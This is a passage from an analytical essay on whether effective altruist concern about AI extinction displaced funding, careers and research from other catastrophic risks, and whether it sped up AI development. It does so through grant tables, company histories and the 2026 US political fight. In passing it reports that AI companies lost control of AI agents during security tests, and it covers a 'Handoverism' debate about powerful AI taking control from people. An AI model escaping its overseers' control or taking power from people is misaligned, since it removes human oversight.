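So the charge that extinction stories make people forget AI's present harms is probably wrong, or right only slightly. There is much less evidence for or against the charge that they make people forget other catastrophes. A better test would be to show people the same headlines and then ask them to divide a fixed sum of public money among AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons, so that giving more to one would mean giving less to another.

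### One foundation's grants

Donors do have to choose between funding work on AI and work on other risks. The most important donor here is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Cremer and Kemp added up its grants as of 1 December 2021 and found $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risks. They noted that some of the AI money had nothing to do with existential risk.

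The later figures in this table come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Period | AI | Biosecurity | Biosecurity as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants up to December 2021 | $196 million | $99 million | 34% |
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 15% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 16% |
| 2026 | On course for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far | Not yet known |

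The first row covers several years of grants, while each of the others covers one. The categories may also differ slightly, since the later AI figures are for technical safety research, security and building up the field. Even so, AI spending has clearly grown. In 2026, the foundation approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is more than four-fifths of everything it had spent on AI by the end of 2021.

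Biosecurity's share fell by half between the first two rows, then stayed about the same because both budgets roughly doubled in 2025. If biosecurity had kept its earlier share of the combined total, it would have received about $140 million that year instead of $65 million. Calling the $75 million difference displacement assumes that the donors would have given as much in total without their fears about AI. That is doubtful, because those fears are a large part of why they are giving more.

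A cause's share of funding can also fall while the money it receives rises. Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, gives an example in *Nuclear power advocacy*. Grants for nuclear energy fell from 17.5% of its fund in 2023 to 1.7% by early 2026. But the fund grew from $570,000 to $18.15 million, so the money for nuclear energy tripled, from about $100,000 to about $309,000.

Something similar seems to have happened at Coefficient. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the foundation directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%, so its giving grew by at least $333 million. AI grants grew by $183 million, which leaves at least $150 million of growth for everything else, if the two sets of figures count grants the same way. In 2026, nearly all of its funds had larger budgets than before, and it was also giving much more to global health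 and farm animal welfare.

This is good evidence that AI grants haven't caused cuts to the foundation's other programmes as a whole, but it doesn't show that those programmes lost nothing. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in the same letter that the foundation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". He also wrote that it usually moves money between causes until the last dollar does about as much good in each. Under that approach, whenever someone proposes an excellent AI project, projects on other risks have to be a little better to win funding. A pandemic project that just missed the standard in 2025 might have received a grant if there had been fewer good AI projects, and nobody outside the foundation can count such cases.

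We can't tell from the published totals how funding for risks other than AI and pandemics has changed. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* fund sits outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity programmes but still concentrates mainly on those two dangers. It has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million, which looks like a huge increase on the $37 million of 2021, but its total could grow without any more spending on nuclear war or volcanic winters.

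*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) gives a clearer breakdown for a second donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances. The fund allocated $34.33 million in 2025, including about $29 million for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity. The remaining $2.8 million or so covered all other causes, including fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics as well as other global catastrophes. Critics who say that longtermist donors neglect nuclear war and connected failures are right about this fund, regardless of what it would have funded if nobody had worried about AI.

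### Other donors and other fields

Coefficient's priorities matter less to a field that has many other funders. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists the main donors to AI safety and estimates what each gives. Its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The figures are often guesses based on public information, and the totals count some money twice because some donors give through others on the list.

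The growth would be striking even if these totals were much lower. By the figures Balwit gave in her reply to Torres, longtermist giving was 2% to 4% of climate philanthropy. The 2026 estimate for AI safety alone is 20% to 36% of her climate figures. Climate philanthropy may also have grown since then, so the real proportion could be lower, but the comparison is less reassuring than when Balwit made it. AI safety is also far less neglected than it was, and its neglect was one of the main reasons for putting AI first.

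The money for AI did not necessarily come from climate work. Philanthropists who have long funded clean energy aren't an obvious source of grants for alignment research, and governments and companies spend far more on clean energy than philanthropists do. If Coefficient stopped funding AI, most of the world's climate budget would be unaffected. Even Giving Green's small fund grew more than thirtyfold while AI safety was expanding.

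Some of the AI money is also new to philanthropy. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, and the bulletin's estimate for 2026 is about $250 million. That money comes from the growth of AI, so it wasn't available to pandemic researchers before. The foundation's programme on resilience to AI covers biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as the safety of AI models. A better system for detecting new pathogens could therefore be counted as AI spending, even though it would be just as useful against a natural virus.

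Nuclear security is in a worse position because it has depended on fewer donors. The MacArthur Foundation, once the field's largest private funder, announced in 2021 that it would leave. In 2024, Ord cited a collapse in arms control funding as one reason to think the danger of nuclear war had grown. AI probably does not explain MacArthur's decision, because the foundation is outside effective altruism and announced its exit well before the largest increases in AI grants.

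But donors who say they want to prevent global catastrophes could have done more to fill the gap. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone. A tenth of that, about $35 million, would make a big difference in a field where one donor's departure mattered so much. Nuclear work does get some support from such donors. In 2025, the global catastrophic risks fund run by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, supported diplomatic channels and research.

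Coefficient might answer that the $35 million does more good in AI. But a donor who shared the views of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament and cared mainly about people alive now would have found underfunded work on nuclear risk very attractive.

The funding evidence supports the complaint about priorities more than the complaint about displacement. Several donors who could fund work on any catastrophe spend most of their catastrophe budgets on AI. There is little sign that they have cut other grants to do so, and no sign that they much affect what the rest of the world spends on climate change.

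### Careers

Even if a donor has enough money to raise every budget at once, nobody can do two full-time jobs. Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on its grants for AI safety and biosecurity, and that these fields have more promising projects than people to carry them out. It has encouraged the organisations it funds to raise salaries to compete for talent. Higher pay in AI safety may attract engineers from technology companies, but it may also attract the best staff of a charity that works on pandemics.

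80,000 Hours has become much more direct about asking people to move to AI work. When it turned most of its effort to AGI in 2025, it still said that not everyone who wanted to do the most good should work on AI. By 30 November 2026, Rodriguez was asking listeners of the organisation's podcast, including those already working on other important problems, to spend the next year on AI safety (*It's still up to us in 2027*, 2026). She said it was "extremely painful" to ask people to stop working on those problems.

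Rodriguez says she used to answer "Yeah, maybe" when such people asked whether they should switch, because many of them were already saving children's lives or protecting animals. She changed her advice because she thinks that AI companies could soon hand most of their research to their own models, and that humanity could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. She says people can go back to their old work if we get through that period.

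Her timetable affects both the losses and the gains from switching to AI work. She cites an estimate by Claire Zabel of Coefficient that someone who takes three months to switch has only nine useful months left in the year. They would have to do at least a third more good per month in AI than in their old job to break even by the end of the year. Delaying the switch by a month would reduce what they could still achieve by about 11%. If the danger lasts longer than a year, the three months matter less, but switching is also less urgent.

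The promise that people can return is also more realistic in some fields than in others. A charity that hands out malaria nets can probably hire and train new staff within months. A small group of specialists in nuclear winter or volcanic eruptions may have spent ten years building its knowledge, and could lose much of it if three members left. A pandemic could also start while the experts are away. Rodriguez acknowledges that she might be wrong about the timing, which is a reason to be more careful about asking people with rare skills to leave.

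Her appeal is strong evidence that an influential organisation wants people to move from other causes to AI, but it doesn't show how many will. She says that people who look into switching often drop out once they see how much work it involves. Among the people she mentions who have switched or are switching, one came from global health and another from running operations at an education company. Only the first move takes someone away from another of the movement's causes, and neither takes anyone away from preventing a different global catastrophe.

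The same problem arises with the statement on 80,000 Hours' *About* page that the organisation has helped over 1,000 people move into work on AI risk. The total would be stronger evidence of displacement from other risks if most of them had been training in epidemiology than if most had been software engineers. To measure displacement, we would need to know what they left, what they would otherwise have done, and whether someone equally good replaced them.

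Surveys of which causes effective altruists would put first don't settle this either. Suppose 20 of a movement's 100 members put AI first, and another 100 people then join because they are worried about AI. The share who put AI first rises from 20% to 60%, although none of the original members have changed their minds or their jobs. A survey that followed the same people for several years would be more informative, especially if it also recorded where they worked.

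80,000 Hours' change of direction also has a less visible downside. The organisation used to introduce people to a range of problems and help them choose. If it now sends nearly everyone towards AI, a student who might have become a good biosecurity researcher may never hear that the job exists. Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders, and she relies on Zabel's advice about which AI jobs matter most. So one foundation's view of the danger from AI can affect where people work as well as which projects get grants.

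### Research

In one fairly clear case, a new danger drew researchers away from work on other risks. Jehn and colleagues divided the literature on global catastrophic and existential risk into ten topics. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the number of new documents about pandemics rose, while the number on every other topic fell or stayed the same. Scientific publishing overall did not dip that year, so a general slowdown doesn't explain the change. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers who had been studying other risks spent more of their time on pandemics. The effect seems to have been temporary, since the literature grew from about ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 a year by 2023.

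AI doesn't appear to have had the same effect, at least up to July 2024, when the data end. It was the largest topic among the specific dangers, but climate change was a close second. Founding texts and work on governance dominated the early literature. After about 2010, the literature spread more evenly across topics, and their shares then stayed fairly similar, with somewhat more variety in the last few years. Since the field grew fifteenfold while the topics roughly kept their shares, most of them must have grown, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had caused the rest of the field to shrink.

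Still, these figures are a weaker guide to 2026 than to earlier years, because they stop before the biggest increases in AI funding and well before Rodriguez's appeal. They also leave out work by climate scientists who never use the terms "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and much of the AI safety work that appears only on forums or company websites. Both omissions affect comparisons of the two topics' sizes. If the AI boom is now having the same effect as COVID-19 did in 2020, a repeat of the study should find that the number of papers on other risks stopped growing or fell from 2025 onwards.

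How much talent AI takes from climate work also depends on whether the same people would consider doing both. In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, the philosopher Schliesser (2026) observes that those who fear climate catastrophe and those who fear AI are "almost completely distinct groups" that rarely interact in earnest, but gives no figures. This description fits the wider movements better than academic specialists, some of whom, such as Kemp, have written about both. Jehn and colleagues also found that papers on climate change and on AI both share many references with the field's founding texts.

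If Schliesser is right about the movements, AI safety probably takes few people directly from climate campaigns, because climate campaigners weren't inclined to join it. It might still attract young people who haven't yet chosen between the two. Schliesser worries instead that the separation keeps AI safety from learning from climate campaigners, who have spent decades finding out how hard it is to restrain a technology when people disagree about who should pay and what kind of society they want. He thinks people who fear self-improving AI show little curiosity about why those campaigns failed, and he doubts they will manage the danger well without that curiosity.

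The two groups could also help each other. Many environmentalists already object to the growth of data centres because of its effect on the climate, and people who want to slow the development of AI have reason to limit the computing power available for it. Both could therefore support a proposal to restrict new data centres, even if they still disagreed about which catastrophe was more likely.

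## Whether the worldview has made AI more dangerous

Even if fear of AI took no money from other causes, it could do harm by leading people to build dangerous systems sooner. People who worried about superintelligence helped to start or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies now closest to building it. Some left-wing critics hold this against longtermists and effective altruists, while the Trump administration accuses the same groups of holding AI back.

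### How fear of AI helped to start AI companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Thiel and Tallinn were early backers. Musk also invested, and told CNBC in 2014 that he had wanted to keep an eye on a technology he thought might be dangerous, rather than earn a return. Google bought DeepMind that year.

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. The two men founded OpenAI with several others in December 2015. The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer based on AFP interviews, reports that Musk helped create it to guard against AI. Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, then joined OpenAI's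 board.

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, they said they left to build a company that put safety first, and they believed they could lead on safety only by building advanced models themselves. At each step, people who feared what an existing developer might do started another one.

Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky wanted OpenAI shut down, which may have influenced what Altman said about him, but Altman was in a good position to know why the company began.

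Anthropic has close personal links to effective altruism. Karnofsky once shared a home with Dario Amodei and later married his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that both Amodeis deny being effective altruists. Torres quotes a *New York Times* profile in which Dario Amodei, who had just read Kurzweil, tells a friend in 2007 that AI could surpass the human brain within their lifetimes. His interest in superintelligence therefore began long before there was much money in it, though reading Kurzweil doesn't make someone a longtermist.

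Business Standard's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* gives Anthropic's funding history, part of which is in this table.

| Date | Amount raised | Lead investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $124 million | Tallinn | $461 million |
| 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | $3 billion |
| 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital | $4.5 billion |
| Late 2025 | $13 billion | Iconiq | $183 billion |
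| May 2026 | $65 billion | A group including Altimeter and Dragoneer | $965 billion |

Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was effective altruism's best-known donor until a court convicted him of fraud. Other investors associated with the movement also joined Anthropic's early funding rounds. The rounds that Tallinn and Bankman-Fried led raised $704 million, about 0.5% of the $141 billion Anthropic has raised in total. But no venture capital firm led a round until 2023, when several were more interested in OpenAI. Without the early money, Anthropic might not have lasted long enough to attract the rest.

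### Profit and national rivalry

Most of Anthropic's later investors, who include Amazon, Alphabet, Samsung and Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, had ordinary commercial reasons to invest. Commercial money soon dwarfed philanthropy at OpenAI too. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, more than 30 times Open Philanthropy's grant.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market launch also describes a commercial race. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his close reading of the filing, that the company's core plan is to use its AI to improve the next generation of AI. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A company with no interest in the far future would face the same pressure.

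Governments also have their own motives for developing AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration opposes regulation because it fears losing ground to China and because a slowdown might hurt the stock market. Officials who call AI extinction a hoax still want the United States to build the most powerful systems.

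Longtermist ideas therefore explain how the race began better than why it continues. If every longtermist left the industry, investors would still want a return and the Pentagon would still want to stay ahead of China. Longtermism can still be partly responsible for the race, even though others have since joined it.

### What would have happened without them

Critics who say the movement made AI more dangerous need to show that powerful AI would otherwise have arrived later, and that the lost time matters more than the safety research the movement funded. Defenders need to show that Google or another developer would have built similar systems almost as soon, with less concern for safety.

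An October 2026 leader in The Economist agrees with the critics that effective altruists have probably sped up AI. The leader, which appeared in Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, says that they helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic because they thought people who understood the dangers should control AI, but that "by creating more labs, and thus competition, they have probably accelerated AI's progress". It doesn't estimate by how much.

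ChatGPT is good evidence for that judgment. Google had advanced language models in 2022 but had not released a comparable chatbot to the public, and it hurried to catch up after OpenAI did. TIME has reported that Anthropic also had a working chatbot that summer and held it back. This made little difference, since OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later.

Earlier history supports the defenders. Google started its own neural network group in 2011, before it bought DeepMind, and its researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Someone would probably have built large chatbots eventually, even without the movement. The movement may have brought them forward by one year or by ten, but nobody has a good way to measure how much.

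Even if the movement greatly sped up AI development, that wouldn't settle whether it made AI more dangerous. Suppose that without the movement AGI would arrive in 20 years, with 100 people working on safety until then, and that with it AGI arrives in ten years, with 600 people working on safety. The total safety work would triple, from 2,000 person-years to 6,000, so technical research might be in better shape. But governments would have only half as long to negotiate treaties, which additional researchers can't do for them.

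A geneticist at a conference of effective altruists told AFP that without the movement's pioneers, nobody would take AI safety very seriously today. That is probably too strong. Singer's defence of the movement, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, points out that Alan Turing had already warned in the 1950s about machines that might eliminate their creators. But a fair account of the movement's effects has to include that it paid for much of the AI safety research when few other donors would.

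Competition can make AI more dangerous even if it doesn't make advanced AI arrive sooner. If two companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful company with an independent 1% chance joins them, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from about 9.8% to 10.7%.

| How the two older companies respond | Chance each causes a catastrophe | Chance that at least one of the three does |
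|---|---|---|
| They carry on as before | 5% | 10.7% |
| They copy the newcomer's precautions | 4% | 8.8% |
| They hurry to stay ahead | 6% | 12.5% |

With only the two older companies, the chance was about 9.8%. The newcomer is five times as careful as its rivals, but it still raises the risk unless it makes them safer. In this example, it would have to bring each rival's risk down to about 4.5% to make up for its own.

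There is evidence of both responses. When Anthropic committed in September 2026 to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. But both companies had lost control of AI agents during security tests, and Anthropic still told investors that it had to automate AI research to keep up. The argument for founding Anthropic depended on the company's example having more influence than the competition it created, and after five years it isn't clear that the example has.

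### Whether longtermists can choose not to build it

Torres charges that the founders of AI safety couldn't give up superintelligence without giving up utopia. Bostrom's definition of existential risk lends this some support, since it counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe. But his ethics strongly favour waiting. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. If humanity's future could last several billion years, ten million years is less than 1% of it.

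By that calculation, a longtermist should welcome a century-long pause if it lowered the risk from AI even slightly. The values behind Bostrom's definition may rule out giving up superintelligence forever, but they don't explain why anyone would race to build it.

The belief that someone will build superintelligence anyway explains the race much better. Altman gave it as his reason in 2015, and many people with no interest in a posthuman future share it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, has compared stopping technology to "ordering the tides to stop" and concluded that the United States might as well lead. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) quotes his remark as an example of technological determinism, which Loi and colleagues find among longtermists.

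People who fear AI have also repeatedly called for its development to stop or slow down. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not agree. None of the leading companies paused. Musk signed the letter but announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later, so a signature does not necessarily show a commitment to slowing AI development.

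The institute's October 2025 statement went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The public could therefore keep the ban in place indefinitely, even if scientists agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely.

Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026. In September, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to The Free Press Journal's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Slams Dangerous Ideology*, the essay warned that no competitive pressure justified letting AI's capabilities outrun people's ability to align and monitor it. Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic would accept the evaluators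 whether or not other companies did. Mowshowitz takes its stock market filing to mean that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

Anthropic's condition is understandable, because a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But each company can say this about the others, and if they all do, nobody slows down. A government could solve this by requiring all of them to slow down. The American government could give the same excuse about China, though, so the two countries would also need an agreement.

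Torres would reply that someone who wants to build superintelligence more slowly still wants to build it, and Torres thinks even an aligned superintelligence would almost certainly end our species. This is a fair objection to Amodei's essay, which called for a slower pace rather than a ban. It also applies to Yudkowsky, who wants to stop now but still hopes for a transhumanist future.

It is a poor objection to the 2025 statement as a whole, because many signatories have no such goal. They include Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, whose broadcasts regularly attack transhumanism. A person can ask for superintelligence to wait because she wants her children to live, without having any plan for the distant future. Torres has a better case against some of the organisers. The Future of Life Institute's founders include Tegmark and Tallinn. People who agree to a temporary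 ban may also disagree bitterly about when it should end.

AI safety writers are now discussing whether to build such systems at all. In November 2026, they were arguing about "Handoverism", a plan or tendency to let very powerful AI take over control from people. Some accused Anthropic of it. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196*, his summary of the debate, that if people can't avoid handing over power without doing something even worse, perhaps they shouldn't build those AIs. This suggests that the worldview doesn't prevent people from considering that option.

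### The American dispute of autumn 2026

The political fight began soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei published his essay. In mid-September, the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Sacks said that organisations linked to the movement formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

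Later that month, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House. It accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families" and "future hypothetical people over the living", and named Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. Curi and Caputo note that some Democrats and Silicon Valley figures dislike the movement too.

Other attacks focused on power. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, said effective altruists were trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that he also compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. In late October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged that a network of political committees, charities and research groups had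 planned a campaign to win public support for an AI slowdown.

Campaigners usually coordinate, so Wang's allegation would be serious mainly if the campaigners had hidden who was paying or said things they knew to be false. Their opponents were organised too. The political committee Leading the Future, which set out to discourage AI regulation, began with more than $100 million, including money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the committee was struggling and committees that favoured AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

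Left-wing critics attack the movement for serving the AI industry. The New Republic, a progressive magazine, argues that effective altruism lets rich people present the pursuit of wealth as a moral duty. It also says the movement's way of calculating how to do the most good encourages deference to a chosen elite and excuses concentrated power. Loi and colleagues similarly complain that extinction is a convenient risk for AI companies to worry about.

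The two camps share more premises than their politics would suggest.

| Question | Trump's officials and allies | Left-wing critics |
|---|---|---|
| Who has too much influence? | Effective altruist donors, researchers and campaigners | The same donors, along with other technology billionaires |
| Who gains from fear of AI? | Large companies that can afford heavy regulation | Large companies that would rather discuss extinction than present harms |
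| Do hypothetical future people get too much weight? | Yes, at the expense of Americans | Yes, at the expense of poor and marginalised people |
| Can anyone stop the technology? | Not according to Sacks | Yes, according to Torres |
| What should the government do? | Keep regulation light and stay ahead of China | Regulate present harms; Torres would also prevent superintelligence |

Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, gave the right-wing version of the argument about large companies. He said on Fox News that a "coordinated campaign to scare people" would benefit "some of these incumbents", Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reports. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to a collection of his remarks on the conservative site Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw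 Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture means getting the rules written to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

This could happen whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose that safety tests cost each developer $20 million a year. Anthropic, which had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*), would hardly notice the expense. A start-up with $40 million a year in revenue would spend half of it on the tests. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by requiring tests only for the most powerful models, and the possibility of capture doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

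Disliking the people who give a warning does not show that the warning is wrong. Talking Points Memo, a liberal news site, calls the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism absurd, and says their prominence among people who fear AI makes it wary. But it adds that none of this makes AI safe. The administration has partly conceded the point. Its Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risk at its first meeting in October, and assigned Michael to set up a system for reporting incidents.

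Effective altruists reply that both sides describe only part of the movement. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and development have received much more money than AI for many years (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). That is a good answer to the claim that the movement consists of AI campaigners, but it doesn't address the charge that its AI donors helped start a race.

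The accusations of speeding AI up and of slowing it down can both be true. People connected with the movement helped start AI companies between 2010 and 2021, and many now want to restrain them. Someone who regrets that the companies were started could still support restraining them. But Sacks and Torres can't both be satisfied, because being suspicious of effective altruists leads them to make opposite demands.

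People in this debate would disagree about an agency that tested AI models before release. In August 2026, Sacks called such a proposal a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where people queue for driving licences, and predicted that the delays would let China win. Loi and colleagues, who propose assessments of fundamental rights, might support an agency that tested for discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities. Torres would probably consider even a strict agency inadequate if it could eventually approve a superintelligence. Amodei could accept the tests more easily than Sacks or Torres, because they would slow his competitors as well as him and still leave him free to build a superintelligence.
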